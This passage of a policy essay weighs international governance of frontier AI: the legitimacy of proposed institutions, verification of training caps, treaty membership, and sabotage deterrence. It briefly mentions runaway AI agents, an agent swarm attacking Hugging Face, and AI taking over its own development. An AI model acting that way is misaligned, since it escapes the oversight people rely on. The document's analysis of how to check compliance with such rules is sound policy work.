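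They allow that an institution that fails one or two tests may still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, life without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to improve. Advocates of a halt to superintelligence could appeal to this exception, but they would have to show that the danger is real and that the council in charge would accept correction. The second point is harder to show when the council consists of two governments that answer to nobody else.

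Under this standard, China's refusal to join a global AI authority would not make the authority illegitimate, because China is not a democracy, though it might make the authority useless. A poor democracy that joined a coalition only because it needed chips would not have fully consented, because consent carries little moral weight when refusing would cause great hardship.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that good results are not enough to make AI governance legitimate, and that it also needs at least a minimum of democracy, which much existing governance lacks. The Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026 is an example. Technology executives briefed the governments, and Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry. Apart from the members' own representatives, nobody from civil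 society or the global South spoke, and no women did, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

### Seven designs against the five tests

Only GPAI has a record to judge. The other entries are forecasts based on each design.

| Design | Continuing consent of democracies | Basic rights | Benefit over alternatives | Integrity | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | High: states join freely and decide by consensus | Safe: it coerces nobody | Low: advice and tools only | Mixed: few useful tools in its early years | Medium: it publishes reports once members approve them |
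| Universal agency | Potentially the widest, but the United States objects | Probably safe | High only if it can inspect the leading states | At risk if it exempts the powerful | Medium: public findings, secret company data |
| Coalition of willing states | High among founders, doubtful for states that need chips | Mostly safe, unless sanctions hurt poor countries | Medium: China may stay out | At risk if members use safety rules to win a race | Medium: laws are public, compliance less so |
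| Two-power halt | Low: two governments decide, one of them undemocratic | Doubtful: research bans and possible attacks on data centres | Very high if superintelligence would be fatal | At risk: each power can block inspections at home | Low: much of the research it polices would be secret |
| Single Western developer | Low: allies have no guaranteed vote | Depends on who controls it | Uncertain: one race ends, another may speed up | At risk if beating China comes before safety | Low: a secure site and few outside experts |
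| International developer | Medium: founders vote, but unequally | Depends on who controls it | High if it has no rivals and stops in time | At risk: it would largely police itself | Low: it would keep its methods secret |
| World government | Fails if members can never withdraw | Unknown, with no refuge if it turns bad | Highest in theory, but very slow to build | No outsider could hold it to its promises | Depends on a free press within it |

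GPAI does well on consent and rights largely because it imposes so few obligations. It does poorly on benefit, and a feasible body that could prevent a disaster would have a better claim to support. Among the stronger designs, a universal agency best balances these criteria, provided that the leading states let it inspect them. If they refused, the agency would lose both its integrity and its usefulness.

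Continuing consent implies that a state may leave the treaty, but a halt that any state could leave at will would not restrain states for long. MIRI's draft tries to satisfy both demands by letting a state withdraw after it has given up its large chip clusters. Periodic renewal of the treaty, which Buchanan and Keohane mention as one way to test continuing consent, would give members an easier way to leave but increase the risk to everyone else.

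Secrecy causes the other conflict, because an AI authority would hold information that could help someone build a weapon or a dangerous model. Buchanan and Keohane treat transparency as a strong presumption that good reasons can override. An authority could meet much of it by publishing its votes, budget, procedures and inspection results. Auditors from several countries could check what it keeps secret. This would be harder for an authority that develops AI than for one that inspects it, since most of what a developer produces would be sensitive.

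### Who has had a say so far

AI can harm people even when neither they nor their government had any part in regulating it. Cancer-detection software trained on data from rich countries still misdiagnoses patients in the global South, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (2026).

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body, contains the best-known figures on representation. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, a 2022 GPAI declaration and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) were parties to all of them, and 118 were parties to none.

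| UN regional group | Members | Parties to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The figure of seven is less informative than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and only G7 members could have joined them all. The count of 118 is more informative, but it gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. More than half of the world's people live in G20 countries, which had endorsed at least the G20 principles. The sample also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state adopted.

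Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* objects that it makes sense for G7 members to take the lead, since AI has advanced most in their countries. This is a reasonable defence of G7 members drafting the first rules, but a poor reason to leave other countries out of decisions about risks they would share.

Representation has improved since 2024, at least in agreements that place no duties on states. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on inclusive AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon joined, bringing the total to 91 (Eastern Mirror, 2026).

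However, signing declarations gives a country little control over the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that American and Chinese dominance limits other countries' access to AI and their ability to shape standards and infrastructure. Emrys Schoemaker, in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), says governments with limited capacity face pressure to align with a powerful bloc, and recommends that they cooperate regionally. A coalition that offered these countries chips but no vote would add to that pressure.

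### What people say they want

Most people favour international rules in principle. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, and about three quarters wanted international laws on AI (*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) also found that most wanted countries to work together on common threats even if that meant compromising some national interests, though its questions were not specifically about AI.

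Opinion is more divided on slowing down. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. Between 45% (Germany) and 51% (Britain) wanted a pause in development to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. Majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind others in return for a safer approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Trump voters favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, and nearly half said the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

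Americans as a whole seem to want both AI safety and continued competition with China. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 81% in the same poll put safety ahead of leading the race, yet 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. A president could cite these results for or against a treaty.

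Support for rules also depends on who would enforce them. In 25 countries surveyed for the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. Even among Americans, only 44% trusted their own government to regulate AI, while 47% did not, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. A halt run by Washington and Beijing would therefore give the decision to the two powers that the fewest people in the survey trusted to regulate AI.

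## Whether compliance could be checked

People who don't trust the US or Chinese government to regulate AI might still accept an agreement between the two if outsiders could check that both were keeping it. An inspector would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Companies' own reports would not be enough, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers.

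In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that what a state declares is true and that it has left nothing out. Omissions are harder to find, because inspectors can't question the staff of a data centre they don't know about.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

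MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues rate the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, but real training gets perhaps 40% of that, the 4 × 10¹⁴ from the earlier examples. The time a run takes is then

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second)

One chip would need 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years. The table also shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model once better algorithms had reduced the compute needed.

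| Chips | Today | After two years, if the compute needed falls threefold a year | After one year, if it falls sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 years | 9 years | 16 months |
| 16 | 5 years | 7 months | 30 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 12 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 46 minutes | 7 minutes |

(Today's times are two and a half times longer than those in MIRI's own schedule, which assumed faster chips.)

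Small clusters matter less because they are slow. Someone with 16 chips would need five years to exceed the cap and would have to keep the project secret throughout, while the owner of 100,000 chips could exceed it in a working day. MIRI's schedule starts with the largest sites for this reason.

Better algorithms shrink this margin. The table uses the threefold and sixtyfold rates from MIRI's research, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats as the two ends of the range. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters.

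The level of the cap matters just as much. MacAskill proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for an international developer. It would take 1,000 chips 79 years to exceed that cap and 100,000 chips more than nine months, so inspectors could ignore nearly everything except giant data centres.

### Following the chips

Chip records are the easiest evidence to obtain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors could count new chips at a handful of factories and track each one to a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

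Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to small firms, but a million chips in one place could exceed the 10²⁴ cap in 42 minutes. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, as would stockpiling by governments before an agreement took effect.

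New chips could also report their location. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The method fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key and reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against this before the method is used.

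Counting new chips at the factory could start now if the manufacturers cooperated. Exported chips may soon have to report their location. A committee of the US House of Representatives has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require this, and the Senate's annual defence bill contains a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. China is unlikely to welcome American tracking devices. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese scepticism to 2025, when Nvidia drew a rebuke after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

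### Satellites and electricity records

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The values in the last column come from the formula above.

| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, odd on such a small building | 3 days |
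| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample but none of the smaller ones. The sample included only a few small ones, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records show a data centre's steady load day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and cold stores have the same pattern. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but a 0.1 MW data centre would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary businesses.

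Satellite monitoring is already possible and requires nobody's permission, whereas checking electricity records requires the utilities' help. Neither method could enforce MIRI's cap on its own, because a site with 1,000 chips can break the cap in a month but is too small to stand out. Both methods are much better suited to a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, or with difficulty even 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put a large cluster on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large training runs need constant repairs, and technicians can't get into a sealed capsule. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, something interrupted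 the work about every three hours. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count its chips, install cameras and return to check that none have been removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin doing this immediately. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one.

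If inspectors can't distinguish training a model from using one, they can still have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let operators turn them back on. MIRI's promise that people could keep using existing models therefore depends on inspectors being able to make that distinction.

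One fairly simple remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Answering a question in text requires sending little data, whereas chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such limits with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

Inspection fails where the host refuses entry, which is most likely at military data centres. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses the dispute to show that each extra visit gives more assurance but also more opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Barnett is more hopeful because the two countries later accepted intrusive checks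 on their nuclear missiles, and suggests that satellite images, power use and supply records could partly replace visits to sensitive sites.

### Auditors in the laboratories

Counting chips can't show whether researchers are working on a forbidden method. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place auditors inside each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change them. They could also question employees and watch them work.

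Companies already keep most of these records, and many log their employees' screens and keystrokes. Auditors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each is for. They could then enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that design their successors, or a limit on how long an AI agent may work unsupervised.

One objection to audits is that the auditors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that rivals already get them through spies, hacking and employees who change jobs. This is partly true, but a government that tolerates some theft may still refuse to hand everything over to the auditors.

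The volume of material would also make compliance difficult to check. Even METR's six-day investigation of OpenAI's runaway agents relied on unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts. Permanent auditors would have more time but would face new material every day. They would probably need AI to read it, and both governments would have to trust that AI.

Auditors also see only the companies they inspect. To find a secret team elsewhere, governments would depend on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and their own spies. Baker and colleagues count these as three of their six layers of checking, each meant to provide evidence on its own. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Barnett notes that few people can do frontier research, so others might notice if several disappeared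 into a government programme. Such disappearances would no longer be a useful sign once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Governments could place auditors in AI companies now, much as inspectors already work inside banks and nuclear plants, but rival states have not tried such an arrangement with each other for AI.

### Devices that report what chips are doing

The other three layers are technical and are meant to confirm what chips are doing without revealing the model. Security features inside a chip could record its work. Taps on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips. Power meters and other sensors could estimate the total work a data centre has done, to compare with what its owner declares.

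Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work on computers both sides trust and see whether the results match. If an owner has falsified a share *f* of the records and inspectors rerun *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the records were false, 60 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that rerunning always exposes a false record. But the same program can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, and a false record might fall within what they allow.

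The totals have to be accurate too. A site with 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If sensor readings could be off by 5%, about 5 × 10²³ operations a month could go unexplained. That would be enough for a forbidden run in two months, or in six days at a site with 100,000 chips. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at plants that handle tonnes of plutonium.

Engineers are testing parts of this system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with rerunning computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Lawfare argues that confidential computing, a feature of existing chips that shields a calculation from outsiders,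 is good enough to start with. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried an approach based on it. But Anthropic took part willingly, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state with physical access to them.

Devices are the least ready method. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but that most methods needed years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026) that the methods still varied in maturity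 and needed more tests.

### Would auditors be enough?

AI Frontiers argues that compliance could be checked. Auditors with full access could support many years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better verification devices. Hidden projects would need chips, and manufacturers' sales records would show how many had gone missing.

Sceptics answer that a developer breaking the rules may not need one big site. Rahman (2026) calculated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that many small clusters, each below the reporting limit, could together exceed the caps. As remedies, Rahman proposes a register of chips, limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and rewards for whistleblowers. The most sceptical view considered in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade.

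The records of Nvidia and TSMC also don't cover the AI chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Chip factories are currently too large and complex to hide, and inspectors could count new chips there if China let them in. For chips made before the agreement, other countries would have to rely on Chinese records and their own intelligence.

The optimists and the sceptics are partly talking about different agreements. A slowdown of a few years works as long as no hidden project overtakes the laboratories under inspection. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because a secret site with 1,000 chips would need seven years to complete a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A ban lasting decades has to keep every hidden project below a fixed level of ability, which gets harder each year as algorithms improve. The optimists therefore have the better case on a slowdown, at least while training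 needs so many chips, but the sceptics have the better case on a long ban.

Both agreements would be much harder to check if someone had already trained a very dangerous model. Finished models are easy to copy and run, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that an owner has deleted every copy.

### A trial that would settle it

Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to find out whether their instruments could verify that underground tests stayed within the size limit set by a 1974 treaty. The two governments had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. It came into force in 1990, with new rules for checking compliance.

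An AI version would need two parts. In the first, each country would open a working data centre with about 10,000 chips to the other's inspectors. On some days, the host's best engineers would try to hide forbidden training runs among the ordinary work. The inspectors would have to identify those days, and a separate team would record what secrets the inspectors had learned in the process. If the inspectors caught all 20 of 20 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident that their true detection rate was at least 86% (0.05 to the power of 1/20). To claim a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, they would have to catch 59 out of 59.

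The second part would test the sceptics' main point. Each government would hide about 1,000 chips on its own territory, at one site in some rounds and spread over many in others. The other side would have six months to find them using satellites, sales records and interviews. If the searchers usually succeeded, a strict cap would look enforceable. If they caught the runs inside the data centre but couldn't find the hidden chips, governments could still check a slowdown at known laboratories but should not rely on a cap as low as 10²⁴. If they missed the runs as well, inspectors would have to keep the chips switched off, or governments would have to wait for better devices.

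The two governments could plan such a trial in the AI dialogue they agreed to hold. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, urged the US government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance, and recommended that national AI institutes build the technical skills together. The first part of the trial needs only one data centre in each country. The second part would be harder to arrange, because a government that learned how to find hidden chips would also learn how to hide its own.

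## Whether states would join, stay and act against outsiders

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in. An AI treaty would therefore need ways to attract members, keep them, and deal with countries that stayed out. Governments have managed all three for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but have had less success with chemical and nuclear weapons.

### How the ozone treaty got everyone to join

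The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members from 1990 and to stop selling to them from 1993. They could also refuse products that contained CFCs. An outsider would soon have had to make its own CFCs and sell its refrigerators to other outsiders, and each new member made that harder. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes much of the treaty's wide membership to this threat.

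China and India had large home markets and cared less about trade. In 1990 richer members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. It had $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

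The United States also had an unusually strong reason to lead on the Montreal Protocol, because it stood to gain even if no other country acted. In 1987 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs on its own, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. In AI, the government with the strongest developers expects to lose a great deal through restraint, and most of the benefit would depend on China holding back too. CFC makers could also sell substitutes, while a developer that stops training frontier models has nothing equivalent to sell.

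### Who stayed out of the nuclear treaty, and who left

Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. About 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave members help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. Many members also relied on American military protection, and in the 1970s the United States used that reliance to make South Korea and Taiwan drop secret weapons programmes.

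Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. The countries that seek them anyway are mostly those that would lose little from sanctions, so sanctions look less effective than they are. Chip controls would probably also deter mainly the countries that need foreign chips.

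India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The United States and Japan cut off aid and loans to India after it tested bombs in 1998, but had lifted most of these penalties by the end of 2001. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear goods, which wanted India's friendship and its market, exempted it from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full inspections. Other large countries that stayed out of an AI treaty could expect similar treatment.

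North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice a day before it ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, counting the 89 days of notice that had passed in 1993. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, three years and nine months after the announcement. A country that had 100,000 H100 chips when it left an AI treaty would need only a few weeks for a frontier training run.

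### Trade and force in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with outsiders. Members may not sell them the most dangerous listed chemicals, and since 2000 the ban has covered a second list that includes chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. These restrictions helped to bring in the United States. The American chemical industry lobbied for the treaty, even though it would send inspectors into their factories, and warned that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect in April 1997.

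After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, the threat of American air strikes made Syria join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. But the threat did not make Syria keep its promise not to use chemical weapons. The treaty's investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017.

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their absence does limited damage because other states' restraint is still useful if one country keeps a chemical arsenal, whereas one reckless AI project might make everyone else's restraint pointless.

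### Why a small tariff can hold a climate club together

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) uses a model to show how large a penalty for outsiders has to be. The model divides the world into 15 regions, and each decides whether to join the club. Members charge an agreed price for carbon emissions and apply the same tariff to all products from outsiders, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

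Without a tariff on non-members, countries free-ride and the club breaks up. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent keeps nearly all the regions in. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff cannot hold a large club together. The cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price because countries make the cheapest emissions cuts first, while the penalty for staying out is limited by how much a country trades.

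An AI agreement would resemble the expensive club more than the cheap one. China exported goods worth about $3.6 trillion in 2024, so a 5% tariff in every other country would raise at most about $180 billion a year. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that Anthropic is advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if that figure covers ten years of sales, China would need only 6% of the market for its sales to match the tariff revenue. The $30 trillion is a sales pitch to investors, but a government that believed even part of it would not give up frontier AI to avoid a small tariff.

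Incomplete coverage is also a bigger problem for a ban on superintelligence than for a climate club. A climate club that covers 90% of emissions gets most of the possible benefit, but a ban that covers 90% of the world's chips might achieve nothing if somebody used the other 10% to build superintelligence.

### What members could lawfully do to an outsider

International law lets a government suspend some of its obligations towards a state that has wronged it, a response known as a countermeasure. A state that never joined a treaty would not break it by training a large model, so the training alone would not give other states the right to take countermeasures, although using the model to attack them would. Against a peaceful outsider, members would mostly be limited to actions they were already free to take.

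| Measure | Legal position | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or models | Usually lawful, though trade rules restrict export bans that have no security reason | Smuggling, home-made chips and retaliation |
| Sanctions by individual governments | Lawful if they respect existing treaties | A large economy may outlast them |
| Sanctions by the Security Council | Binding on every UN member | The United States and China can veto them |
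| Cyber sabotage | Usually a violation of sovereignty, and possibly a use of force if it wrecks equipment | The target can repair the damage and hit back |
| Bombing a data centre | Illegal without Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence | War |

Chip controls are the strongest of the lawful measures, and the United States already uses them against China to protect its lead, but they invite retaliation. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. China can also restrict exports of rare earths and minerals such as gallium and germanium, which chip makers need. Chip controls would therefore hurt members as well as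 outsiders, and the members most dependent on Chinese minerals would be the first to want exceptions.

The United Nations Charter bans the use or threat of force. A government may defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers accept that it may strike first if an attack is about to happen. The usual standard comes from the American secretary of state, who wrote after a dispute with Britain in 1837 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a few months would not normally meet that standard. Someone who expected superintelligence to kill everybody could answer that it would be too late to act once an attack was imminent. But if governments accepted that argument, any of them could use it to justify bombing a rival's laboratories.

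Force also has a mixed record in stopping weapons programmes. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. American and Israeli forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Fifteen months later, after another war, CBS News reported that Trump and Xi were still calling on Iran to keep its promise not to build nuclear weapons. The raids on data centres that MIRI's draft allows as a last resort might delay an outsider, but it would learn to hide its next site better.

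### Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals may restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, others would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of it, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. No country would try because each would expect to be sabotaged.

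The sabotage could escalate. Spies would first watch the project, and agents inside it might quietly spoil its training runs. Cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling would follow, and finally missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are so easy to damage that this standoff already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what they would attack and when, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that no bid for dominance is under way. They also want controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

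Their strategy needs no signatures, so no state can defeat it by staying out. But it depends on each side noticing a dash in time. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which leaves little to see from outside, or mistake ordinary work for a dash. Missing a breakthrough would let the project finish, and a false alarm could start a needless conflict.

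Escalation is a more serious concern. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that attacks on the home territory of a nuclear power could lead to a much wider war. Sabotage also has to be repeated, because each attack only delays a project, whereas nuclear deterrence works only as long as nobody carries out the threat. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. If each attack on an AI project delayed it by six months and had a 3% chance of starting a war, holding the project back for ten years would take 20 attacks, and the chance of war would be 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

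MIRI objects that some governments and companies will not be deterred, because they expect superintelligence to bring them unlimited wealth and power. This depends partly on how certain sabotage looks to them, since they would gain nothing from a project that others are sure to wreck. But the objection is a good one if sabotage usually fails.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another even without a written strategy, and that clear limits would make sabotage less dangerous. The threat could also make inspections more attractive, because a government that let auditors in would gain some protection from attack. AI Frontiers, which credits Hendrycks with the idea of placing auditors throughout rival laboratories, treats sabotage and export controls as a fallback if a country refuses the auditors. Sabotage as a fallback is easier to defend than a permanent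 standoff, though the threat itself may still violate the UN Charter.

### Companies that ask to be slowed down

The chemical industry influenced the Senate's 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2026 parts of the AI industry began to lobby for international rules. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. It warns that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It says no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement.

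The signatories asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, which helps explain why so many could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

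Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), writing that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from. He thought a pause in 2023 would have taught them little.

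Under Amodei's three-part plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. In November Amodei proposed a law that would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely.

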